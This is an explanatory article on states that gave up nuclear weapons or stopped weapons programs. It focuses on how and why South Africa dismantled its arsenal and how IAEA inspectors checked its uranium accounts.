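# States that abandoned nuclear weapons or advanced nuclear weapons programs

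## What a nuclear weapons program consists of, and which states turned back

Several states have given up nuclear weapons or stopped programs that were on the way to producing them. South Africa secretly built a small arsenal and took it apart around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the last of those weapons had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. Libya gave up a secret program in 2003, before it had produced a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, longtime rivals that both had nuclear ambitions, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

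Nine states have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads among them in January 2025, about 90% American or Russian, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026).

So few states have abandoned nuclear weapons or advanced weapons programs that people on every side of the disarmament debate cite the same cases. These cases differ more than they first appear to. How much we can learn from each depends on how far the state had got when it stopped, and judging that requires some knowledge of what a weapons program has to produce.

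### The parts of a program

A usable nuclear force requires fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. It also requires a device that makes the material explode, missiles or aircraft to carry the device, and a chain of command with the people and equipment to guard the weapons, maintain them, and fire them when, and only when, the leadership orders it. A state with such a chain of command has operational control, meaning it can launch and detonate the weapons. Having weapons on its soil does not by itself give a state this control.

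Some of these parts are harder to obtain than others. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American research institute, judged that most states could draw up a blueprint for an early type of atomic bomb, and noted that some American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. Building a reliable weapon that an army would accept is much harder and takes a technical team, special facilities and money. Even so, Carnegie considered fissile material the major technical barrier. In *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, revised 2024), the Union of Concerned Scientists likewise calls the lack of such material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

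Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that a weapon needs. Almost all the rest is U-238, which has nearly the same chemical and physical properties, so separating the two is slow and expensive. The process, called enrichment, usually involves turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, which raise the share of U-235 a little with each pass. Power reactors typically run on uranium with 3.5 to 5% U-235. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons-grade material has about 90%.

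Most of the work of enrichment comes at the low percentages. Natural uranium contains roughly 142 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. At 5% the ratio is 19 to one, so a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already removed 123 of the 142. Reaching 90% means removing most of the remaining 19. For this reason, the Council on Foreign Relations, in *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, describes the last stretch as easier and quicker, and says the "breakout time" of a country that can already enrich is often just months. Breakout time is the estimated time a country with an enrichment plant would need to make enough HEU for one weapon, not including the time to build the weapon itself. Specialists use the term "latency" for the position of a state that could build a weapon within a known time but has not done so.

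Plutonium is another route to a weapon. It hardly occurs in nature, but it forms when uranium is used in a reactor, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the spent fuel in a process called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists rates reprocessing as easier than enrichment because it separates different elements and relies on well-established chemistry. But spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. Reactors are also hard to hide because satellites can detect their cooling towers and the heat they discharge. A reactor built specifically to make weapons-grade plutonium suggests that its owner may want nuclear weapons.

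Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because every nuclear weapon needs it and its quantity can be measured. Engineers' knowledge and weapon designs can't be measured or sealed in the same way, and missiles and aircraft also serve conventional war. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, after some reconfiguration, bomb material, so its output and the level of enrichment are better evidence than the plant itself. Blending HEU with natural uranium ends its military use by turning it back into reactor fuel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the world held about 1,250 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2024. The organisation warns that outsiders have only a limited ability to verify what a country declares, even under international agreements.

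### The treaty and the inspectors

These states broke, avoided or eventually accepted the rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which entered into force in 1970. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as any country that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other countries can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states.

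Under the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV), and all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI). The treaty does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states to enrich uranium, so a country can comply fully and still be only months from having bomb material.

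South Africa built its weapons after the 1967 cut-off date, so it could join the treaty only by giving them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan faced the same choice because Russia took the Soviet Union's place among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The treaty has no separate category for former nuclear powers, so a state that disarms has the same legal status as one that never tried to build weapons.

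Whether the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping their side of the NPT has long been disputed. *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, a journal article on what leads states to give up their arsenals, collects statements from Russian, French and British officials who read the treaty as a right to keep their weapons. Tony Blair, as prime minister, thought it made Britain's right to them absolutely clear. The treaty defines who the five are and obliges them to negotiate on disarmament, but no article grants them a right to keep their weapons. Such disputes have weakened the treaty but not ended it. In May 2026 its review conference closed without an agreed document for the third time in a row, this time because of a deadlock over Iran (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

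Article X also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament were debating such an exit in November 2026. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does the checking, and its inspection work is called safeguards. Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and files an initial report listing the type and quantity of its nuclear material. The agency then assesses whether the report is correct, meaning that the declared items are present in the declared amounts, and complete, meaning that the state has declared everything.

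To check that a state's declarations are correct, IAEA inspectors compare a plant's operating records with the state's reports, measure the stock, take samples, and put tamper-proof seals and cameras on whatever must not move between visits. *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, gives the aim as "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of material. The model agreement did not define either phrase. An advisory group of technical experts spent several years turning them into numbers and submitted its estimates in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material one bomb might require.

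Completeness is much harder to verify. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, routine inspections cover only agreed points in declared facilities, so inspectors may never go near a second, secret plant. The US Department of Energy (2021) describes how the IAEA learned this. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq, an NPT member. In 1993 it found North Korea in breach of its agreement and began a two-year effort to strengthen its methods, and in 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify completeness as well as correctness. This led to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state may sign, which requires it to report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and on related research. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, usually 24 hours and sometimes two hours, and can take environmental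 samples at places the state never declared.

The IAEA's own conclusions show the practical difference. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use for only 75 states. For another 61 with a Protocol, it drew that conclusion only about declared material. Inspection is nonetheless extensive. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits and checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025. Counting declared material is now routine, but finding that nothing else exists takes years of access and is never quite final. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, the year of the Iraqi discovery, so inspectors there had to judge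 whether its declaration was complete while the methods for doing so were still being developed.

### Three things called giving up the bomb

On the fifteenth anniversary of the last warhead shipment from Ukraine, the American think tank Brookings (2011) wrote that nine countries had nuclear weapons, which was better than a world with sixteen. The other seven appear to be Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan. The last three never had a weapon. Counting them with South Africa is reasonable for showing that things could have turned out worse, but it obscures the differences in what each country gave up.

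South Africa is the only state to have built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it. Its program included everything from an enrichment plant to finished bombs, along with institutions that depended on it. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* lists military and intelligence bodies, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the state arms company among those that privately resisted the decision to disarm. Secrecy made disarmament easier in one respect. The government had never admitted to having the weapons, so the public had not grown attached to them and no politician had to explain why the country no longer needed their protection.

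Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited finished weapons from the Soviet Union. None of them had all the facilities needed to produce and maintain warheads, although Ukraine had large Soviet-era missile manufacturers and many nuclear scientists. Some commentators argue that the three never truly possessed the weapons, because they did not have the launch codes for the long-range missiles on their soil. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* counters that they could by all accounts have broken the codes eventually, and that Belarus and Ukraine also controlled large stocks of short-range, or tactical, weapons that needed no codes.

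Libya, Argentina, Brazil, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany, Australia and South Korea all stopped before they had a weapon. This is reversal, whereas renunciation means giving up finished weapons, whether home-built or inherited. Reversal leaves no bomb to take apart, so the evidence consists of plants, material, purchases and intentions, which are easier to dispute than a warhead. Reversal is also easier for a government. People tend to mind losing something more than never getting it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. A government giving up an arsenal has to overcome this effect, while one that cancels a program halfway has had less to grow attached to, though it may have spent heavily and made promises to its generals.

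The article then compares these cases with the one that matters most for disarmament, an established nuclear power giving up its arsenal. Its "hard case" has three features: the state dismantles everything, it has an active weapons industry with people who depend on it, and its public culture favours keeping the bomb. No historical case has all three. South Africa meets the first and most of the second. The post-Soviet states meet the first and partly meet the other two. They partly meet the third because Soviet schools and media had taught for decades that nuclear weapons kept the country safe. Reversals in the strict sense have none of the features. The cases therefore offer limited guidance for Washington or Moscow, but they are more useful for the narrower question of whether a state can bargain away a capability it has only recently gained.

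### The seven states side by side

The table compares the seven states' warheads, dates and payments, which differ widely. The figures for South Africa and Ukraine come from Brookings, though in other accounts South Africa's dismantling continued into 1991. ABACC is the joint agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, under an agreement that the Arms Control Association dates to 1991.

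| State | Held at its peak | Stopped | Received | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six weapons and a partly assembled seventh, all home-built | Dismantled 1989–91; joined the NPT in 1991 | No negotiated payment; an end to its standing as a nuclear outsider | IAEA, after the weapons were gone |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads, plus tactical weapons | Agreed in 1994; last strategic warheads left on 1 June 1996 | Security assurances, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with dismantling | Russia took in the warheads; IAEA safeguards on the material that stayed |
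| Belarus | Soviet SS-25 intercontinental missiles, plus tactical weapons | 1992 agreement on their return; last missiles left in 1996 | Security assurances, American help with dismantling | As for Ukraine |
| Kazakhstan | Soviet strategic missiles and bombers with their warheads | Last warheads left in 1995 | Security assurances, American help with dismantling | As for Ukraine |
| Libya | Imported enrichment equipment; no weapon | Announced in December 2003 | Relief from sanctions, restored relations with the United States | IAEA, with American and British teams |
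| Argentina | Enrichment outside international inspection; no weapon | Inspection agreement of 1991 | The same openness from Brazil | ABACC and IAEA |
| Brazil | Enrichment outside international inspection; no weapon | Inspection agreement of 1991 | The same openness from Argentina | ABACC and IAEA |

Three of the rows contain a security assurance, which is a political promise to respect a state's security. Unlike a security guarantee, it carries no duty to defend that state.

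Each of the seven states in the table counts as a success for diplomacy only if it really had the capability, negotiated it away, and did not later regain it.

Whether a post-Soviet state held the capability depends on whether it had operational control of the weapons. For Libya, it depends on how close the imported equipment had brought the country to a bomb. A government that surrenders something it could not have used sacrifices less, and its decision is weaker evidence about governments that could use what they have.

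A state can give up nuclear weapons without negotiating. South Africa decided alone, dismantled its weapons in secret and told the world afterwards, so there was no bargain to enforce. Ukraine reached its decision in three-way talks with Russia and the United States and received a list of commitments in return. If most abandonments turn out to be like South Africa's, they are weak evidence of what offers or threats can achieve.

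Permanence takes longest to judge, because scientists keep their knowledge, enrichment plants may keep running and states can withdraw from the NPT. The Rising Powers Initiative summarises a book about nine states that "capped, curtailed or rolled back" their nuclear weapons programs. Six were South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The other three, India, Pakistan and North Korea, had at most accepted a cap, which is weaker than abandonment, and all three have nuclear weapons today.

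## Political transition as a motive: South Africa

South Africa's bomb grew out of its uranium industry. For two decades after the Second World War, the country was among the largest exporters of uranium to the United States and Britain. South African scientists received American training, and A. J. Roux, the head of the country's atomic energy program, publicly thanked Washington for it in 1966, according to the Nuclear Museum. Around 1969 the scientists built a pilot enrichment plant, the Y Plant, at Valindaba near Pretoria. In 1971 the government approved research into "peaceful nuclear explosives", which American engineers were also studying in the hope of using them for large construction projects.

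The program's aim turned military as the region changed. A 1974 coup in Portugal led to the end of Portuguese rule in Angola and Mozambique. From 1975, Soviet-backed Cuban troops built up in Angola, which bordered South African-controlled South West Africa (now Namibia). South Africa joined the Angolan civil war with covert American cooperation, until the US Congress ended American involvement in 1976. According to *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser 2019), which draws on archives in three countries and interviews with former officials, these events convinced the white-minority apartheid government that it could not count on outside help. In August 1977 the Soviet Union spotted a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert and told the United States, and American protests led South Africa to shut it down.

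President F. W. de Klerk later dated the decision to start the weapons program to 1974, while van Wyk and Möser place the formal decision in 1978. Both dates are defensible because Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on a nuclear explosive and money for a test site in 1974, and the government committed to building an arsenal in 1978.

Armscor, the state arms company, took over building the bombs, and the atomic energy establishment supplied the HEU. Armscor finished the first bomb that an aircraft could deliver in 1982 and the second in 1987, according to *White Elephants* (Babbage 2004). By 1989 there were six, with a seventh unfinished. No more than about 400 people worked on the program at any one time. Officials put its cost at about 70 million rand a year, a small fraction of the defence budget, though the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid, later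 disputed the official figures. The program was ready to expand when de Klerk stopped it. Armscor had just completed a new weapons plant and had drawn up plans for a mobile ballistic missile, which the government had not yet approved.

### What the bombs were for

The government built its first weapons before it had a strategy for them. In 1983 André Buys, who managed Armscor's weapons plant, set up a working group because, as he later said, nobody had worked out a proper strategy. He feared that without one the government might do something irrational in a crisis. Ministers approved the group's plan only in 1986 or 1987.

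The plan had three phases. In normal times the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet or Soviet-backed forces threatened to invade South Africa or Namibia, it would secretly tell the United States and other Western governments about the bombs, hoping they would step in to defuse the crisis. If they did not step in, it would announce the arsenal or test a bomb underground, then explode one over the ocean about 1,000 kilometres to the south, then threaten to use the weapons on the battlefield.

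De Klerk told parliament that his predecessors had never intended to use the bombs. This is compatible with Buys's account, in which the last step was a threat, but a government that makes such a threat cannot be sure it will never have to act on it.

The main audience for the plan was in Washington. Long and Grillot (2000) compare South Africa and Ukraine in *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies* and call the plan "blackmail" of the West. They argue that the bombs made little sense as ordinary deterrents because South Africa had hardly any targets for them, its conventional forces were stronger than its neighbours', and a nuclear strike on Soviet forces would have brought devastating retaliation. The real danger to the government was revolt by the black majority, which nuclear weapons could not deter. Foreign Minister Pik Botha confirmed the outline of the blackmail plan on South African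 television in 1993.

### The order and its date

The first known argument within the government for ending the programme came before de Klerk took power. In September 1988 someone at the top of the Department of Foreign Affairs, probably Pik Botha or his director-general, wrote an unsigned memorandum opposing Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation, which both still favoured a military role for the technology. The writer asked against whom such a weapon could be used "in the sparsely populated openness of Africa", and argued that the policy of uncertainty had deepened the country's isolation without stopping ANC attacks or sanctions. The writer also warned that confirming the arsenal, as the plan's later phases required, might even provoke the superpowers into a pre-emptive strike.

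In January 1989 President P. W. Botha had a stroke. He gave up the leadership of the ruling National Party to de Klerk and resigned the presidency in August. De Klerk won election as president in September and within two weeks appointed a committee of experts to review the weapons program. At a cabinet meeting in November he told Armscor, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the Defence Force to end the program.

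Some accounts treat that moment as the end of the arsenal. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says South Africa abandoned its program in 1989. In 1993 The Independent cited diplomatic sources who believed the bombs had been destroyed early in 1990. The government's own papers rule out 1989 and make early 1990 very unlikely. *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990), a Defence Force paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows that General Jannie Geldenhuys was still clarifying how to take the weapons out of their vaults on 31 January 1990. *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), in the same archive, records that on 26 February De Klerk signed the authorisation to begin.

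De Klerk decided to end the program in 1989 and ordered the dismantling in February 1990. The Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990, and dismantling started in July. Babbage gives early July 1991 as the end of the work, while the analyst David Albright, quoted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, says that by 6 September 1991 workers had removed all the HEU from the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. Both dates can be right if the melting and storage took longer than the disassembly. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and the inventory it gave the IAEA described its nuclear material as of 30 September.

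### Which kind of transition had taken place

Writers on disarmament often cite South Africa as proof that "regime change" leads states to give up nuclear weapons. The phrase can mean a new leader, a new type of government, or a government's expectation that it will soon hand power to its opponents, and in South Africa these happened at different times.

F. W. de Klerk was president when the program ended. He belonged to the same party as his predecessor, P. W. Botha, had sat in Botha's cabinet, and governed under the same constitution, which denied the black majority the vote. The ANC won the first election open to all South Africans in April 1994, and Nelson Mandela then became president. By then the bombs had been dismantled for more than two years. Democratisation therefore cannot have caused the decision to give them up, and Long and Grillot find little sign that South African institutions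 had become more democratic while the program lasted.

It is harder to establish whether de Klerk already expected to hand over power. Soon after taking office he told his cabinet that Mandela should be freed and that the country should join the NPT. On 2 February 1990 he lifted the ban on the ANC, and nine days later Mandela left prison. When he signed the dismantling order that month, he had already committed himself to negotiating with the ANC. He had not accepted majority rule, and formal talks on a constitution had not begun, but he had to consider that negotiations might bring the ANC to power.

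### Rival explanations

De Klerk said South Africa gave up its weapons because the threat had receded. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola had signed an agreement that gave Namibia independence and sent home 50,000 Cuban troops. The Cold War was ending, and the Soviet Union was cutting its aid to Angola, Mozambique and the ANC. De Klerk told parliament that the deterrent had become superfluous in these circumstances. The timing fits his explanation well, except for the fall of the Berlin Wall, which he emphasised in an article that Gulf News published. The Wall fell on 9 November 1989, about six weeks after he had appointed his committee, so it may have strengthened his case but could not have prompted the review.

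The problem with this explanation is that a government can keep a weapon it no longer needs. Peter Liberman, a political scientist whom Babbage quotes, points out that a small leftover arsenal would not have endangered South Africa and that scrapping it saved little money. Babbage adds that no other nuclear state has destroyed its whole arsenal because a threat went away. The lower threat still weakened the case for keeping the bombs, and de Klerk said in a 2017 interview with Möser that it had "robbed" potential opponents of their arguments. This suggests that the change in the region made it easier for him to carry out a decision he already favoured.

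Isolation better explains why South Africa destroyed the weapons instead of storing them. The country had lost its seat on the IAEA's governing board in 1977, and after 1986 it faced broad economic sanctions from the United States and other countries. Joining the NPT was one way back, and it could not honestly join while it had bombs. The evidence for this motive is also unusually early, since the foreign ministry's memorandum of September 1988 predates the agreement on Angola and Namibia. De Klerk recalled that Pik Botha had named two steps that would repair relations with the world: releasing Mandela, and dismantling the bombs and joining the treaty. Long and Grillot attribute the choice to identity. South Africa's white elite had always wanted security as part of the West. During the Cold War it believed that having the bomb would keep the West from abandoning it, but by 1989 it believed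 the bomb would have the opposite effect.

A serious objection to the isolation argument is that the sanctions punished apartheid more than the nuclear program. The CIA (1988) judged that, for this reason, joining the treaty would not bring Pretoria the technical cooperation members normally received, although Pretoria might join anyway to protect its IAEA membership and its prospects in the nuclear trade. The weapons were therefore only one of two obstacles to normal relations, and removing them alone would have achieved little. De Klerk was removing both at the same time, which makes the isolation argument more convincing for 1990 than for 1985.

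Bureaucratic politics explains why de Klerk met so little resistance. Under P. W. Botha the military and intelligence services had pushed the Department of Foreign Affairs aside. The department regained influence in 1988 through its part in the Namibia negotiations, and Botha's illness strengthened it further. Meanwhile the weapons lost their backers. Van Wyk and Möser find that by 1989 Armscor saw a better future in satellites and conventional delivery systems. The Atomic Energy Corporation had also moved towards signing the NPT. De Klerk recalled no forceful opposition at his meeting in September 1989. As noted earlier, Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation did resist disarmament in private, but an agency can lose interest in making bombs and still dislike losing a project, and their objections did not decide the matter. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001),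 which draws on dozens of interviews with South African policymakers, concludes that politicians played the decisive part both in building the weapons and in scrapping them.

The remaining explanation, which Babbage finds the most convincing, is that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the ANC. She draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that the main supporters of binding human rights treaties were new democracies, which wanted to constrain less democratic governments that might follow them. In her view, de Klerk similarly destroyed the weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep a future ANC government from using the bombs or passing them to others.

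Officials disagree about whether fear of the ANC inheriting nuclear weapons motivated the dismantling. Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, said it was an important reason and that he had worried about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Waldo Stumpf of the Atomic Energy Corporation, who took part in the dismantling, denied that de Klerk feared irresponsible behaviour by the ANC. He recalled that transferring power from a white minority to a black majority was complicated enough without also having to work out how to hand over bombs. De Klerk never gave the ANC as a reason. Constant Viljoen, a former general, claimed that de Klerk had briefed Mandela fully and that Mandela had pressed for dismantling, but van Wyk and Möser consider this highly doubtful.

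Recent archival work has not settled whether fear of an ANC government led to disarmament. *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid* (MacKinnon 2025), a review of the fullest recent history, reports that Möser allowed that some white security officials may have had this fear but found no evidence, in the archives or his interviews, that it led to disarmament. Yet the article he wrote with van Wyk cites a foreign ministry note of a lunch with the Atomic Energy Corporation on 14 November 1989, the month of de Klerk's order. At the lunch, the corporation wanted South Africa to join the NPT as soon as possible because the ANC might take over the government. The note shows that people close to the program had this fear at the time, and that officials did not invent it later, but not that de Klerk acted on it. If the fear alone had moved him, he would not have kept the HEU, the hardest part of a bomb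 to replace, which the ANC government later inherited.

MacKinnon's main criticism of Möser's book is that it gives little attention to black politics, including the ANC's clear support for disarmament. That gap affects the whole debate, because almost all the witnesses to the decision to disarm were white officials, who had reasons to present it as statesmanship.

Liberman found partial support for the security, bureaucratic and international explanations, and later evidence has not overturned that judgement. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticised him for leaving out political psychology, meaning the beliefs and personalities of the leaders. The contrast between P. W. Botha and de Klerk supports them up to a point. Botha did not end the program in the eight months between the Namibia agreement and his resignation, though illness and a struggle over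 his succession took up most of that time. De Klerk ordered a review within two weeks. He later said he had thought it "meaningless to use such a bomb in what was essentially a bush war". But he had been a minister on the small cabinet committee that oversaw the weapons, and no document from those years shows him objecting.

The evidence best supports a combination of three causes: the end of the regional war made the bombs dispensable, the wish to end South Africa's isolation gave the government a reason to destroy them, and the new president, de Klerk, was willing to do so. Fear of the ANC probably added urgency for some of his officials. These conditions all came together in little more than a year, so nobody can say with confidence which were necessary.

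### Whether South Africa bargained

De Klerk called the dismantling voluntary. The record supports this for the weapons themselves, but not as clearly for the treaty signature. No foreign government offered anything in return for the bombs, because none officially knew they existed.

Pretoria had been using its signature as leverage since at least 1988, when it asked for talks with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union about joining the NPT. According to an assessment from that year, summarised in the NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023), P. W. Botha would seek concessions from nuclear suppliers and commitments from the IAEA, delay as long as he could, and probably keep his weapons capability even after joining. The forecast was right about the bargaining but wrong about the weapons, which Botha's successor gave up.

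South Africa kept bargaining after de Klerk gave his order. In 1990 and 1991 his government wanted full participation in the IAEA, nuclear cooperation with other African countries and support for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa. Barnard and others drew up a "wish list" of rewards from Western governments, but nobody ever delivered it to Washington or London. *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991* (Möser 2024) shows that Pretoria also came to want the "front-line states", the neighbouring black-ruled countries that opposed apartheid, to join the NPT first, so that it could present its own accession as a diplomatic win. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly pressed them to do so. In early 1991 Angola had still not indicated that it would join soon, and South Africa went ahead without it.

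South Africa received modest benefits for disarming. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, the IAEA's General Conference let the country take its seat again after 12 years, and African states began to cooperate with it on peaceful nuclear uses such as medical isotopes. De Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed before receiving any of these benefits, though he expected disarmament to bring some. A government may want to give up its weapons and still seek as many concessions as it can get for signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

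### Secrecy and the disclosure

Secrecy also helped, because de Klerk could order the dismantling without a vote or a public debate. Only ministers with a need to know were aware of the program, and the expert committee had advised him to keep the dismantling secret too. Opposition parties had never challenged the government on nuclear policy, and the press had barely covered it, so he had no public doctrine to abandon.

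Unlike the dismantling, joining the NPT had to be done in public. De Klerk waited more than a year after ordering the dismantling before he signed, partly because he feared that right-wing whites, who were already watching for signs of weakness in his dealings with the ANC, would see it as a sell-out. They might have opposed the dismantling too, had they known about it.

After South Africa joined the treaty, the government's secrecy led both the ANC and Washington to suspect that Pretoria was hiding bomb components and understating its stock of weapons-grade uranium. The ANC demanded a full account of the program. The discovery of Iraq's secret program had also made foreign governments less willing to rely on IAEA inspections. De Klerk complained that the allegations were turning into a campaign and harming the country's plans to sell nuclear technology abroad.

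On 24 March 1993, De Klerk called a joint session of parliament and announced that South Africa had built six nuclear devices and had destroyed them. According to the FW de Klerk Foundation, most members had expected news of the constitutional talks. In his address (De Klerk 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*), he pointed out that the NPT did not require him to reveal a past program and said he was doing so to remove any doubt about the government's intentions. The next day, the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) similarly described the speech as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad.

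The government had denied for years that it had nuclear weapons. De Klerk insisted that "it wasn't a lie" because the purpose had been to keep people uncertain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. In his speech he also claimed that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. However, MacKinnon reports Möser's argument that South Africa could develop its arsenal chiefly because of American help under Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. De Klerk's claim may hold for weapon designs and bomb material, but American training had helped create the expertise behind them.

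The ANC was not satisfied, saying in a statement that day that the admission had brought the country "one step closer to the truth" (quoted in Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*). De Klerk said that an independent auditor, the physicist W. L. Mouton, had checked that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for and that all the hardware and design information was gone. He also promised IAEA inspectors full access to the former weapons facilities and their records, so that they could check his account against what remained.

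## Proving that nothing was hidden: the inspections in South Africa

Two IAEA inspectors were at the Atomic Energy Corporation on the day de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The agency had been checking South Africa's nuclear declaration, which did not mention a weapons program, for sixteen months. The next day the two inspectors visited the buildings where Armscor had made the weapons.

The inspection team had to judge whether South Africa's declaration was correct and also complete, meaning that it left nothing out. Laura Rockwood, then an IAEA lawyer, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that she and her colleagues settled on the two terms in the office of Hans Blix, the agency's head. They had debated whether correctness already implied completeness, and decided that it did not.

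Inspectors can check that a state's declaration is correct by working through the items it lists, but they have no list of what it left out. Finding one hidden store would disprove completeness, while any number of visits to sites that match the declaration only makes completeness more likely. Inspectors can look for undeclared sites. They can also calculate how much material the declared plants should have produced and check whether it is all there.

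By the time South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991, Armscor had melted down the bomb cores and returned the highly enriched uranium. Demetrius Perricos, who headed the IAEA team, remembers hundreds of kilograms of it lying in a safe as ingots. Weighing and sampling the ingots could show that South Africa's declaration was correct, but not whether there had once been more of them. That month the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked the agency to verify that the declaration was also complete. The team therefore had to reconstruct how much South Africa's enrichment plants had produced since the 1970s. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), who were all involved, later published an account in the IAEA's *Bulletin*.

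### The uranium balance

Inspectors start by checking a plant's uranium records. The opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because instruments are imprecise and uranium sticks to pipes and filters.

An enrichment plant needs a second set of books for U-235. The plant neither creates nor destroys this isotope. It splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of waste, which contains less U-235 than the feed did. If we ignore losses, the feed weighs the same as the product and waste together, and the U-235 in the feed equals the U-235 in the product and waste together. Combining these two statements gives:

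feed per kilogram of product = (product share − waste share) / (feed share − waste share)

As a hypothetical example, with numbers that are not from the South African plant, consider a plant that enriches natural uranium (0.711% U-235) to 90% and records the U-235 share of its waste as 0.30%. Each kilogram of product would then need (90 − 0.30) / (0.711 − 0.30), or about 218 kg of natural uranium. If the waste actually contained 0.35% U-235, each kilogram would need about 248 kg, and 218 kg would yield only about 0.88 kg. An inspector who relied on the records would find about 12% less product than expected, even if none had been removed.

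For a plant that had used enough feed for 500 kg of product, an error of 0.05 percentage points in the recorded uranium-235 content of its waste would change the estimated output by about 60 kg. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates that South Africa's seven bomb cores contained 385 kg of HEU, or 55 kg each, so such an error could make it seem that enough HEU for a bomb was missing, or conceal that amount. If the records put the waste at 0.30% but it was really at 0.25%, the plant would have made about 60 kg more than the records implied, and its owner could have hidden the surplus without altering them.

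The real uncertainty was much larger. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, used the Atomic Energy Corporation's published figures for the Y Plant, which made all the country's HEU. The waste averaged 0.456% U-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 points, and had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life. By the formula, feed sufficient for 1 kg of 90% uranium at the average waste value might have produced anything from 0.72 to 1.28 kg if the waste was within one standard deviation of that average.

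The roughly 370 tonnes of this waste contained about 1,700 kg of U-235, more than twice what Cochran thought was in the HEU. An error of 0.071% of the waste's mass is about 263 kg, and the corporation's published uncertainty, at two standard deviations, was 526 kg. That is more U-235 than ten South African bombs would have contained, though the country built fewer than ten.

The corporation had measured its enriched product carefully but had attached little value to the waste. Staff had filled the waste cylinders in layers without mixing the contents or analysing them accurately. Cochran put the number of cylinders at about 600, while the corporation's chief executive, Waldo Stumpf (1995), spoke of more than 270. The corporation did not publish the size of the gap the inspectors had found, but said that the 526 kg was over five times as large. Cochran reasoned that the gap was therefore below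 105 kg and probably above 88 kg, since otherwise the corporation would have said "six times". A gap of that size would be about two bombs' worth, but this is an inference from the corporation's choice of words, and Cochran accepted that the true figure might be lower.

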